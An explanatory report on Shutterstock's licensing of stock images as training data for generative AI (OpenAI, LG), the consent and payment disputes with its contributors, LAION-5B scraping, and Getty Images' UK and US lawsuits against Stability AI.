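# Shutterstock's licensed training data and the copyright and consent debates over generative AI

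## Scraped images and the first licensed training sets, 2021–2022

Shutterstock, a New York company, runs one of the world's largest libraries of stock photographs, illustrations and video clips, which customers pay to use. Since 2021 it has also sold this collection to technology companies as training data, the images, captions and other material from which an AI model learns. OpenAI, which makes the image generator DALL-E, was an early customer, and LG AI Research, part of the South Korean LG group, followed. Other developers took images from the web without asking the people who made them. Getty Images, a rival stock library, sued one of those developers, Stability AI, in 2023.

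The dispute is partly about money. If AI companies are willing to pay for pictures, the pictures have a market value as training data, and a company that took them without paying may find it harder to defend itself in court. But a library's sale of a picture doesn't mean the photographer agreed to it. Many of Shutterstock's contributors (the photographers, illustrators and videographers who supply it) uploaded their work years before anyone trained an image generator on it.

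### How an image generator learns

An image generator learns from images paired with captions. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of DALL-E 2, which OpenAI unveiled in April 2022. A model called CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP is trained to place an image's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A second model learns to predict the embedding of a matching image from a caption alone. A third, a diffusion model called the decoder, turns that embedding into pixels. During training, developers add random noise to images and the decoder learns to remove it. Once trained, it can produce a new image, starting from pure noise.

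Such a model is supposed to learn what corgis look like in general, but it sometimes memorizes particular images. When OpenAI ran 50,000 captions from the training set through a predecessor of DALL-E 2, it found a few hundred outputs that duplicated training images. Nearly all were simple vector graphics with many near-copies in the data. OpenAI removed the near-copies, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and found no duplicates when it repeated the test. It acknowledged that verbatim reproduction raises questions of copyright infringement. Preventing duplicate outputs resolves only part of the legal problem, because developers also have to copy images to train on them.

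### Scraping and LAION-5B

The code behind a web page often includes a short description of each image, called alt-text, which screen readers read aloud to blind visitors and search engines use to index the page. Scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, here without the rights holders' permission, can turn these ready-made pairs of images and captions into training data at very little cost.

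Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built a public set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs this way, as described in *LAION-5B*. They started from Common Crawl, which has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of around three billion pages about once a month, and extracted the address of each image that had alt-text. Roughly 300 small rented computers then downloaded the images, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, downloading fifty billion images takes four to six months. The team discarded very small files and captions of fewer than five characters.

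In the last and main filtering step, the team used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image. The score was the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The team removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26, which eliminated about 90% of the original 50 billion images. Of the remaining pairs, 2.32 billion had English captions, 2.26 billion had captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion had text in no clear language, often the name of a product or place.

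The captions are rough. A picture of a dog in the snow is captioned "sun snow dog", and some captions are just keywords for search engines. Each entry in the published files gives the image's web address, caption, dimensions and match score, along with scores for sexual content and the likelihood of a watermark. The entries have no fields for the photographer, the copyright owner or the terms of use. The files don't contain the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download them.

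Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. In the same paper, they reported as evidence of its usefulness that subsets had already been used to train Stable Diffusion, the publicly available image generator at the centre of Getty's lawsuits.

### Permission, consent and fair use

Shutterstock tells contributors that copyright is the exclusive right to display, reproduce, distribute and profit from a work. Permission is authorisation from the holder of that right, usually through a licence. Consent, for contributors, is the maker's own agreement to a particular use. A work can be used with permission but without this consent. For example, a photographer may have signed a contract ten years ago that was broad enough to permit AI training, but not have heard of AI training until the payment arrived.

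A company that copies without permission in the United States can plead fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four statutory factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use: a court asks whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work or merely replaces it.
2. The nature of the copied work: creative works get stronger protection than factual ones.
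3. The amount taken: a court considers how much of the work the defendant copied, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market: a court asks what the use does to the market for the copied work, or to its value.

Photographs are usually creative works and scrapers copy them whole, so most of the argument over image generators is about the first and fourth fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. Shutterstock's deals bear on the fourth because they are evidence that a market for training data exists.

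### What Shutterstock sells

A stock library doesn't normally own the works it licenses. Under Shutterstock's contributor terms, the copyright stays with its owner, and the contributor grants the company the right to license the work to customers for use in perpetuity. This right to sublicense lets a designer in Oslo buy a license to a photograph by a stranger in Manila without the two having to negotiate.

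The terms were written with that designer in mind, and they fit less well when the same photograph is sold as training data. Shutterstock cites section 1a, which it says grants it the right to develop new features and products. That may well be enough under the contract, but it is weak evidence of consent, because contributors could learn almost nothing from the phrase "new products" about what the company would do with their work, and they had no option to refuse until January 2023.

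A data licence is a contract that lets a company use a set of works to train AI models and for nothing else. Shutterstock's help pages describe how one works in practice:

1. **Choosing the works.** Staff assemble a set by hand around what the customer's model needs to learn, such as food, animals or road traffic. They leave out certain premium collections and most news and other editorial pictures.
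2. **Adding the metadata.** Each work comes with the contributor's description, keywords and categories. Depending on the deal, Shutterstock adds technical information and labels from its own machine-learning models, and sometimes a location or the age, gender and ethnicity of the people shown. It does not pass on their names or the contributor's.
3. **Limiting the use.** The customer may train machine-learning models on the set, but may not put the pictures in an advertisement or publish them.
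4. **Securing the files.** The customer must have security measures in place to prevent unauthorised distribution.

Shutterstock also says it keeps an internal database of every work in every dataset since the launch, which it needs to pay contributors through its Contributor Fund. The restriction in the third step covers only the photographs, so a customer that trains an image generator on them can still sell the images it produces, as Shutterstock itself later did.

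### From self-driving cars to DALL-E

On 27 July 2021 Shutterstock (2021) announced a subsidiary, Shutterstock.AI, to sell data from a library of more than 400 million images, videos, music tracks and 3D models. It gave autonomous vehicles, content moderation and business process automation as example uses, and did not mention image generators. Two days later Shutterstock (2021) released its first training sets on AWS Data Exchange, Amazon's data marketplace. The sets were aimed at online shops, travel companies, carmakers and electronics firms. Amazon was also to use the content for projects including its image-recognition service, Rekognition.

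All of these customers wanted software that recognises what is in a picture. Shutterstock posted a notice about the datasets on its help site for contributors that month, but a photographer relying on the public examples would have expected the images to be used for tasks such as training a car's software to recognise stop signs. Unlike image-recognition software, software that makes pictures can compete with the photographer.

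OpenAI's partnership with Shutterstock also dates from 2021. The data deal became public on 25 October 2022, when Shutterstock (2022) announced that it would build DALL-E into its website and set up a fund for contributors whose work had helped to train it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the announcement that the licensed data had been "critical to the training of DALL-E". According to Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images — and compensate artists*, contributors seemingly did not know about the 2021 deal when it happened and got no share of it at the time. The help-site notice weakens that account slightly, but it mentioned datasets only in general terms and did not tell contributors that OpenAI had their photographs.

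LG's deal with Shutterstock developed similarly. LG AI Research's *EXAONE Alliance Expands Worldwide* records a memorandum with Shutterstock on 9 January 2022 for joint research on AI that converts between images and text. On 17 November, Shutterstock (2022) announced that LG's EXAONE model was training on millions of Shutterstock's high-resolution images and their metadata, and that Shutterstock would offer the resulting generator to its customers.

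By the end of 2022, then, a developer had two established ways to get captioned images.

| | Scraping, as for LAION-5B | Licensing, as from Shutterstock |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | None from the rights holders | From the library, under its contributor terms |
| Payment | None to the makers | Customer pays the library, which passes on a share |
| Record of origin | A web address, with no author or licence | A database of the works in each set |
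| Quality of captions | Alt-text, often keywords or product names | Descriptions and keywords written to help buyers search |
| Scale | 5.85 billion pairs | At most the library: 424 million images in October 2022 |
| Legal risk | High: rests on fair use or another exception | Lower: rests on the library's right to sell |

Scraping offers nearly 14 times the scale, but that advantage may matter less than it appears to. In the version of DALL-E 2 that Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues tested, the parts that produce images were trained on about 250 million image-caption pairs, and Shutterstock already had more than 380 million images in July 2021. In early tests, adding a larger but noisier set made the pictures worse. So a developer could not easily argue that no library was big enough. It could more fairly argue that a stock library is a narrow sample of the visual world, weighted toward pictures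 that advertisers buy, and that licensing all of it would be expensive.

The result about noisy data also suggests why someone would pay for images with careful descriptions. The evidence is indirect because the cleaner set in that experiment also came from the web. Shutterstock's library also had some images without descriptions, according to LG AI Research, which proposed that EXAONE write them.

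### The rest of DALL-E 2's training data

OpenAI's technical papers suggest that DALL-E was trained on a mixture of images, many of them from the open web, though Altman's remark can leave the impression that they were all licensed. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes 250 million image-text pairs collected from the internet for the first DALL-E. These included Conceptual Captions, a research set of 3.3 million pairs, and part of YFCC100M, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The research version of DALL-E 2 reused those pairs, and its CLIP model also drew on another web collection, which brought the total to about 650 million.

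The public version had a larger training set, filtered for safety and for how good the pictures looked. Ramesh and colleagues do not list the sources of the additional images or give a figure for Shutterstock's. Shutterstock's images were probably among them, since the first DALL-E paper appeared in February 2021 and the partnership only began that year. In its post about the data, OpenAI described DALL-E 2 simply as trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet.

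Shutterstock's account is more reassuring than OpenAI's. On its help page for contributors, the company says its partners trained their technology on datasets licensed from Shutterstock, which is true but omits the web images also used in training. Freethink reported that a spokesperson went further, telling *New Scientist* that the DALL-E on Shutterstock's site would learn only from images licensed there. That would have required a separate model. But in the October 2022 announcement, Altman described Shutterstock as one of the first customers to offer DALL-E through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets outside companies use its models. That sounds much more like the ordinary DALL-E.

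A developer can license some training images and scrape others, and a contract with Shutterstock gives permission only for the works it covers. OpenAI kept combining licensed and publicly available data in later models. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists "publicly available and licensed sources" without giving the share from each. The Phoblographer, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says GPT-4o's image generator was also trained on publicly available data and data from Shutterstock.

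## Payment and opt-out for Shutterstock's contributors, from 2022

Shutterstock sold its contributors' work as training data for 15 months before it announced a fund to pay them, and for about 18 months before it let them refuse. The events came in this order:

- July 2021: Shutterstock starts selling datasets, relying on section 1a of its contributor terms.
- October 2022: It announces the Contributor Fund, the pool from which it pays contributors a share of its data-licensing revenue. The first earnings from the OpenAI datasets follow before the end of the year.
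- January 2023: It adds an opt-out to the account settings, which means that it uses a contributor's work unless the contributor objects. The opt-out applies only to future datasets.
- June 2023: It starts accepting some works for data licensing alone, and lists them in a new Data Catalog.
- August 2024: It splits the opt-out into separate settings for images and video.

The newest contributor terms listed in Shutterstock's *Legal Center* took effect on 5 September 2023. Shutterstock still cited section 1a as its justification in an October 2024 update to its help page on data licensing.

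### What contributors agreed to

Section 1a of Shutterstock's *Submitter Terms of Service* (2019) allowed the company to reproduce, display, sublicense and sell a contributor's work. The 2020 version, in force from that February, extended the right to "any reasonable business purpose", such as new features and products. Existing contributors agreed to the new wording by leaving their pictures on the site. Those who objected had to take their pictures down and lose the ordinary sales from them.

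*The Shutterstock FTC Settlement Is the Smaller Scandal*, a 2026 article from PhotographyTalk, accuses Shutterstock of changing its terms retroactively. This is wrong under the contract, because the 2020 terms rule out retroactive changes, though the effect might seem the same to a photographer with ten years of uploads.

Shutterstock may not have needed the new wording, because it could already sell and sublicense the works, and a data licence is arguably just another sale. But in 2019 it also let contributors opt out of particular kinds of licence, including one that allowed customers to show a model in an offensive or unflattering way. When it began to sell training data, it didn't follow this precedent of asking contributors about a use they might dislike.

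The 2020 terms also make the data deals hard to challenge. Contributors "expressly consent to all the potential uses" that the terms contemplate, and give up any right to demand "particularized compensation" for them. They can't sue Shutterstock as a class, and they need its written consent before acting against a customer they think is misusing a licence. A contributor can still take an individual copyright claim against Shutterstock to court, but very few would do that over the amounts the fund pays. A judge may therefore never decide whether section 1a covers the training of an image generator.

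### How the Contributor Fund pays

Contributors as a group receive an average of 20% of what Shutterstock earns from data licences. The more of a contributor's works and metadata a purchased dataset contains, the larger that contributor's share. At that rate, if a customer paid $1 million for a set of 10 million images, contributors would receive $200,000, or two cents an image, and a photographer with 500 images in the set would get $10.

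Ordinary sales pay contributors between 15% and 40%, according to Murphy (2023), in *Is there a way to pay content creators whose work is used*. The 20% rate is slightly above the bottom of that range and half the top. Murphy, a lecturer in digital media at CQUniversity in Australia, explains that Shutterstock doesn't pay by influence because nobody can determine how much a single training image contributed to what a generator produces. Volume can be counted, but paying by volume means that the only good photograph of a rare subject earns the same as one of many near-identical photographs.

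The same pool includes earnings from AI-generated images that customers download on Shutterstock's site, and Shutterstock pays out whenever enough has built up. TurboSquid's *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?* describes the same arrangement for 3D models on that Shutterstock-owned marketplace, with payments every three to six months.

A contributor's earnings summary shows a figure in a column headed "Contributor Fund", but it doesn't list the works sold or name the buyers. Shutterstock says the works don't appear in the download history because its staff put datasets together by hand and customers can't buy them on the website. This explains the missing downloads but not the missing list, since Shutterstock already has the records in its internal database.

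The Data Catalog shows works that Shutterstock has accepted solely for data licensing since June 2023, not what it has sold. Works in the ordinary marketplace are also automatically available for data licensing unless the contributor has opted out.

D.R., a contributor in Portugal with about 30,000 works, complained of being unable to tell whether any of them had gone into AI training, or how Shutterstock had worked out the pay. The complaint appears in the CMA's *Contributor responses to the Interim Report* (2026), a set of letters to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority about a planned merger of Shutterstock and Getty Images. (Getty called the merger off after a regulatory hurdle in Britain, as Ray reported in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* (2026).)

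Most of these letter writers opposed the merger, and several of their letters follow the same outline, so the letters are not independent evidence. One contributor wrote that people typically cannot opt out of the AI deals individually, although contributors had been able to do so for three years. The writers' own account records are better evidence than their general claims.

### What the payments come to

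After a payout in May 2023, the stock photographer Robert Kneschke tried to estimate the fund's size. According to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million*, he asked 58 other photographers what the fund had paid them and how many images they had on the site. The median payment was $0.0069 an image and the mean was $0.0078. Some of the photographers may have taken a small risk by answering, because the terms then in force treated royalty payments as confidential.

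Kneschke multiplied the median payout per image by the 615 million images that Shutterstock reported in its library, which gives a total payout of about $4.24 million. If contributors received 20% of the revenue from the data licences, those licences were worth about $21 million.

At the median rate, 5,000 images earn $34.50 from the fund. Contributors needed $35 in their accounts before Shutterstock would pay them, though ordinary royalties also count towards that minimum. According to several of the letters to the CMA, the lowest royalty for an ordinary download is ten cents, which is as much as 14 or 15 images earned from the fund.

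The $4.24 million figure is rough. It is calculated as if every image in the library had been in the datasets and had earned the same amount, and it uses the median where the calculation needs a mean. Using Kneschke's mean instead raises the payout only to $4.8 million and the implied contracts to $24 million.

The sample is a bigger problem, because Kneschke's respondents supplied far more images than most contributors. They had a median of 2,112 images and a mean of 6,343, while Murphy's figure of about two million contributors works out at roughly 300 images each. The rates also varied a lot. One photographer with 1,480 images received $0.0378 for each, more than five times the median, which is unlikely to have happened if every image had been in the same sets. The pool also holds money from AI-generated downloads, so some of the $4.24 million may not have come from data licences. The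 result is probably best read as a few million dollars.

Kneschke compared the payment with Shutterstock's reported sales of over $215 million and net income of over $32 million, and concluded that two-thirds of a cent per image, twice a year, was not fair. Murphy had argued in February, before most contributors had any figures, that "any compensation isn't the same as fair compensation".

The money comes on top of ordinary royalties and requires no extra work from the contributor. The 20% rate probably isn't the main reason the payments are small. If Shutterstock had passed on every dollar, the median would have been about three and a half cents an image, and the photographer with 5,000 images would have received $172.50. Even then, contributors would have been splitting a few tens of millions of dollars across hundreds of millions of images. For contributors to receive a payment worth having,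 AI companies would have to pay much more for the datasets, and Shutterstock would have to pass on a larger share.

Later payments could be smaller still. Victoria Sergeeva, a contributor in Turkey who has supplied Shutterstock since 2010 and has 16,960 works there, told the CMA that the fund had paid her once, $5.35 in October 2025. At Kneschke's median rate, a portfolio of that size would have earned about $117. It is unclear from her letter whether she had opted out at some point or customers had bought very few of her works. Her account had no list of works, so she may have had no way to check how many they bought. One payment can't establish a trend, but it makes the 2023 average a poor guide to what a particular contributor will get.

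### Consent after the fact

The complaint about consent doesn't depend on the amount. One unnamed contributor told the CMA that the works in the OpenAI and LG deals had come in under terms that predated the sale of content for AI training. Sergeeva wrote that contributors had no meaningful opt-in control beforehand. (Under opt-in, a library uses a work only if its maker agrees first.)

This is hard to dispute as a description of the sales before January 2023, whatever the contract allowed. Shutterstock's examples at the 2021 launch did not include image generators, and contributors who learned of the OpenAI deal from the October 2022 announcement had no opt-out setting until January.

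The opt-out applies only to future datasets, so it could not undo those sales, and it came too late for any contributor to keep work out of DALL-E 2. Under the 2020 terms, a licence that Shutterstock has already issued remains in force permanently, even if the contributor later deletes the picture. The picture also continues to influence any model trained on it unless the developer retrains the model without it.

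Contributors then had to compete with the resulting AI-generated images. When a customer generates an image on the site, Shutterstock adds it to the library for other customers to license, but it doesn't accept AI-generated images from contributors. It says that no individual can claim ownership of an image that draws on many artists' work, and that it can't check whether the makers of other generators paid the artists whose work they trained on. Both concerns are reasonable, but the policy lets Shutterstock sell AI-generated images alongside photographers' work while barring photographers from selling their own there.

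Shutterstock shares revenue from generated images, which compete with contributors' work, with those contributors through the fund. It is unclear whether they lose more than they receive. Sergeeva reported that from July 2025 her income fell in several months to a half or a third of its 2023 and 2024 level, even though her portfolio had not shrunk. She blamed the growing concentration of the market, but her figures don't rule out AI images or a general fall in demand as causes.

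The objection is weaker for later deals. On 11 July 2023, six months after the opt-out appeared, Shutterstock (2023) announced a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with training data. In March 2026, Shutterstock (2026) announced a major expansion of its training datasets. Contributors could keep their work out of datasets made for these customers, so the argument over such sales is about whether not opting out counts as agreement.

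### Shutterstock's reply and the 1% figure

Shutterstock defends its data as properly licensed because contributors granted it the rights by contract. It also says that it pays for past as well as future use, since the fund covers the datasets it sold to OpenAI before the fund existed. When Shutterstock (2023) published its TRUST principles for AI in November 2023, it said that the fund had already paid hundreds of thousands of artists and that only about 1% of contributors had opted out.

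The contractual point is a decent answer to the charge that Shutterstock had no permission, and back pay is much better than no pay. But paying contributors afterwards can't show that they would have agreed beforehand, so the defence depends heavily on the 1% figure as evidence of consent.

On Murphy's count of two million contributors, 1% is about 20,000 people. Some of the other 99% certainly knew about the deals and were content with them. Murphy likewise found one of his own photographs several times in the scraped dataset LAION-5B and chose to leave it there because he didn't mind.

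Still, contributors who dislike the deals could have several reasons for not opting out. Many may not know the setting exists, especially those who uploaded a few hundred pictures years ago and seldom log in. Others may have worked out that opting out gains them little. If OpenAI has already trained on their photographs, refusing the next deal gives up a payment without undoing that training. PhotographyTalk suggests that contributors may also fear retaliation from the platform, but offers no evidence.

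The figure may also be out of date. It dates from ten months after the opt-out appeared, yet PhotographyTalk was still repeating it in 2026. It also measures the share of contributors who opted out, not the share of images withdrawn. If contributors with the largest portfolios were the most likely to opt out, the share of the library withdrawn would be well above 1%.

Shutterstock could settle much of this by publishing data it presumably has: the opt-out rate among contributors who have logged in since January 2023, or among those who have opened the settings page. Asking a random sample of contributors to choose yes or no, with neither answer preselected, would be even better. Without such data, the 1% opt-out rate shows that few contributors objected strongly enough to find the setting and change it, but it is weak evidence that the rest approve.

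### Adobe, Getty and an alternative default

Several of the letters to the CMA describe Adobe as the fairer model. Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, on work from its own stock library, Adobe Stock, and pays contributors an annual bonus for it. Sergeeva received $286.70 from Adobe in September 2025, about 54 times her payment from Shutterstock a month later. The comparison is incomplete because she didn't give the size of her Adobe portfolio. The two payments also differ because Adobe was paying for the training of its own product, while Shutterstock was passing on a share of sales to other companies.

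Adobe looks less different from Shutterstock in the choice it gives contributors. Adobe (2016) already took a perpetual, royalty-free licence to use contributors' work for "developing new features and services", more than three years before Shutterstock adopted similar wording, and Adobe (2024) kept the phrase. Contributors grant that right when they submit their work, with no separate question about AI, which suggests that Adobe lacks the "opt-in mechanisms" one contributor credited it with. Since the 2016 licence was royalty-free, the Firefly bonus also looks more like a voluntary payment than one Adobe owed.

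Getty Images banned the uploading and licensing of AI-generated art in September 2022, according to *Shutterstock's New Generative AI Tool Will Pay Artists*. The ban protected Getty's photographers from AI competition inside its library, a protection Shutterstock's contributors did not get. But a ban on AI uploads doesn't settle whether a library may train AI on its contributors' work or what it should pay them. Sergeeva, who has supplied Getty for as long as she has supplied Shutterstock, mentions no AI payment from Getty.

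Sinima, a newer video platform, comes closer to opt-in. According to gen-ai.news' *Worried About AI Training on Your Videos?* (2026), its creators set their own permissions for AI licensing and keep 85% of the fee, compared with an average of 20% at Shutterstock. Sinima values eligible footage at $4,000 to $7,500 an hour, so a creator would earn $3,400 to $6,375 for an hour that sold at those prices. However, those are the platform's own valuations, and it had only just left beta in October 2026. An hour of video is also a very different product from a photograph.

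Requiring contributors to opt in would probably leave a library like Shutterstock with far less training data to offer, at least at first. If the 1% opt-out rate is mostly due to people ignoring the default, they would ignore the opposite default too. If only 1% of contributors, with average portfolios, had switched the setting on in 2023, Shutterstock would have had about 6 million images to offer instead of 615 million. By comparison, the image-producing parts of DALL-E 2 had trained on about 250 million image-text pairs. Shutterstock could have raised its number by asking contributors directly and offering them more money, which is roughly what its critics wanted it to do in 2021.

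## Getty Images' lawsuits against Stability AI, from 2023

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London on 16 January 2023 and in Delaware on 3 February. Stable Diffusion had been released in August 2022 for anyone to download. It was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a scraped dataset that includes links to pictures on Getty's websites.

Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its images without consent. In its letter of claim, Getty put the number of links at 12 million, and in its American suit it also alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). No court has confirmed either figure. Stability admitted in London to using "at least some" images from Getty's sites. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith declined to make a finding on the number in her judgment of 4 November 2025,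 *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025), partly because filters may have removed some of the pictures before training.

The London suit originally made six claims:

| Claim | What Getty alleged | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stability copied Getty's pictures to train the model | Getty dropped it |
| Outputs | The model generated images that infringed Getty's copyright | Getty dropped it |
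| Database right | Stability infringed Getty's rights in its picture database | Getty dropped it |
| Secondary infringement | Stability imported and distributed an infringing copy, the model itself | Getty lost and appealed |
| Trade marks | The model put Getty's watermarks on new images | Getty won in part |
| Passing off | The watermarks misled the public | The judge did not rule on it |

### Where the training took place

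Nobody disputed that training Stable Diffusion involved copying. Stability said it downloaded each image to Amazon's cloud storage, then made temporary copies in the memory of the training processors. But UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and Stability said those computers were outside the UK.

Stability tried to have the training claim struck out in July 2023, but Smith let it go to trial. Getty dropped the claim in June 2025, shortly before closing submissions, after acknowledging it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped the outputs claim, because Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. The database claim depended on the other two.

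The court did not decide whether training on unlicensed images is lawful. In a ruling on 16 December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), Smith dismissed the abandoned claims but wanted the order to record that Getty had fought them up to closing submissions and then dropped them. She didn't want anyone to suggest later, in Britain or abroad, that the court had ruled on them.

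Getty also had trouble proving that it had the right to sue. Photographers still own the copyright in many of its pictures, and for those works it relied on exclusive licences from contributors, who it said probably numbered more than 50,000. Of the 14 sample licences examined at trial, seven were not exclusive. Getty had also chosen 17 works for which it would set out the ownership in detail. Stability agreed not to dispute that it had trained on all 17, but Getty abandoned its claims over four and failed to prove that it owned another two.

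### Whether a model is an "infringing copy"

That left secondary infringement, which in UK law means importing or dealing in an infringing copy rather than making one. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the import must be an "article", and the importer must know, or have reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Under section 27(3), an imported article also counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

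Getty used that subsection to get around the problem of location. It argued as follows:

1. The article is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model generates.
2. Making the weights involved copying Getty's pictures.
3. If Stability had done that in the UK, it would have infringed copyright.
4. People in the UK downloaded the weights, so an infringing copy entered the country.

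On this argument it didn't matter where the training happened, or whether the weights contained any of Getty's pictures. Getty accepted that they didn't.

Stability replied that an article has to be a physical object, but Smith concluded that it can be intangible. The Act treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying it. In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but courts generally read statutes in the light of later technology, and she thought the words were broad enough to include cloud storage. She also reasoned that if an electronic copy can infringe, it would make little sense to leave authors unprotected when somebody imports one over the internet.

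Smith accepted Stability's other argument, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held Sony's copyright work for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case decided that the chip was an infringing copy, but only while it held the work. Getty took this to mean that an article's status depends on how it is made, not on what it later contains. Smith pointed out that the chip had contained a copy at some point, whereas Stable Diffusion's weights never had. In her view the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned during training, so the model was not an infringing copy and the claim failed.

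Getty's reading is closer to the literal words of section 27(3), which concern how an article was made. It would also reach a long way. Suppose an illustrator abroad photocopies a book without permission, studies the photocopy and draws something new. The drawing might then be an infringing copy if someone brought it to Britain, even if it looked nothing like the book. Getty could reply that photocopying is only preparation for drawing, whereas exposing the weights to the pictures is how a model gets made. That is a real difference, but it still stretches the word "copy" a good deal. (Smith found the analogies that came up at trial too controversial to be helpful.)

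The finding that the weights store no copies has weaker support than it may seem to. Stability's expert, Professor Brox, compared LAION-5B, which is about 220 terabytes when downloaded, with an early version of the model, which is 3.44 gigabytes. The model therefore has about 0.6 bytes for each of the dataset's 5.85 billion images, so it can't have stored them all, but it could have stored a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of images it has memorised. Getty neither argued nor offered evidence that this had happened with any of its works. A claimant who could show that the model had memorised a particular photograph would have a different case from Getty's.

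Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, also warned that developers could avoid UK copyright by copying works abroad and importing the results. Smith answered that Parliament can't have meant to cover a model that isn't an infringing copy. This follows from her reading of the Act, but it doesn't stop developers from doing what Lane described. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, suggests that the ruling could discourage companies from training AI in the UK, even though the government hopes to make the country a global hub for AI.

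### The watermarks

Getty's one success came from a flaw in Stable Diffusion. The model had been trained on so many watermarked pictures that it sometimes generated new images with a version of the watermark on them. Smith found that some early versions of the model had infringed the trade marks of iStock, a library Getty owns, and that a later one had infringed Getty's own.

She called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". The finding against the later version was based on a single image of a Japanese temple garden. She couldn't tell how often such watermarks had appeared in real use, and there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated one with the newest versions in the case. She also rejected the broader claim that the watermarks had damaged Getty's reputation or given Stability an unfair advantage. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the models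 concerned.

### The appeal

In the December ruling, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She thought Getty had a real prospect of success because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". No court had considered that question for an AI model before. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Getty argues on appeal that she gave too little weight to the explicit wording of section 27(3).

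Mills & Reeve expected the appeal to also cover whether the model contains copies. But Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, write that the court won't address this question, and Slaughter and May point out that Getty never claimed at trial that the model contains copies.

Getty was due to argue the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment appears to have followed by early December.

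If Getty wins on the law, it already has many of the facts it needs, because Smith made findings in case she was wrong. She found that people in the UK had downloaded the later versions many times, perhaps millions. She also found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that its training data came from the web without the owners' consent and included Getty's watermarked pictures. In an internal chat in June 2022, two months before the release, staff discussed removing watermarks from the dataset and predicted that people would complain about being neither asked nor paid. One wrote that "there is going to be a ton of noise over it" whatever the legal position.

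Slaughter and May note that the Court of Appeal would then have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. The judges could therefore address the lawfulness of training even though Getty dropped that claim.

Even a complete victory for Getty on appeal would leave much of the industry unaffected. Getty accepted that using Stable Diffusion through DreamStudio, Stability's own website, involves no import, because the model stays on servers outside the UK and the user receives only images. Smith said that remote services of this kind could never amount to secondary infringement, whichever reading of the Act is right. Companies that don't let people download their models would therefore still have an incentive to train abroad, since they could keep the weights on a foreign server and sell access to British customers.

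### The case in California

The American suit is more likely to test whether the training itself was lawful. Stability argued in London that it had trained the model in the United States on copyright works, which should make it hard to argue in an American court that the copying happened elsewhere.

After two and a half years of litigation in Delaware, Getty withdrew its suit on 14 August 2025 and refiled the same day in Northern California, where Stability had admitted that the court had jurisdiction over it. The new complaint makes seven claims: copyright infringement, false copyright information, and five based on trade marks and unfair competition. Stability asked the court to dismiss all but the copyright infringement claim.

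On 23 April 2026, the judge dismissed only Getty's claim about false copyright information, and allowed Getty to amend it (Thompson, 2026, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). Getty had argued that a distorted watermark gives false information about who owns an image. American law requires the defendant both to know that the information is false and to intend it to help or hide infringement. The judge took this test from *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a recent appeal ruling in another photographic dispute. In its complaint, Getty appeared to concede that the watermarks were an accidental by-product of training, which made intent hard to argue.

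Bloomberg Law lists copyright among the claims that Thompson found sufficient to go forward, but that claim went forward because Stability hadn't challenged it. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order doesn't show that Stability infringed anything, and it doesn't address fair use.

According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the two sides had until 18 September 2026 to gather evidence and until 19 October to complete private mediation with retired judge Louis Meisinger. Unless they settle, the trial is to start on 18 January 2028, nearly five years after Getty first sued in Delaware.

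### Suing and licensing

Shutterstock has earned money from AI companies since 2021 without having to prove which works they used or where they trained their models. A data licence identifies the works, and the customer pays for them wherever its computers are. But a licence binds only the companies that sign it. Shutterstock's contract with OpenAI can't establish whether Stability needed a licence too, and if courts decide that it didn't, some of Shutterstock's customers may question whether they need to pay.

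Getty has reportedly spent about £7 million on its UK claim against Stability AI, according to Slaughter and May. That is roughly twice the $4.24 million that Robert Kneschke estimated Shutterstock's Contributor Fund had paid out in May 2023, and very few photographers could afford it. Getty has so far obtained a narrow trade mark ruling, the chance to appeal, Stability's internal messages and a block on some prompts. A licence would not have produced the last two.

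Photographers had little say in Shutterstock's licensing of training data or in Getty's lawsuits. Getty relied on contracts that gave it control over legal claims about their work, and the court let it proceed without adding the photographers to the case.

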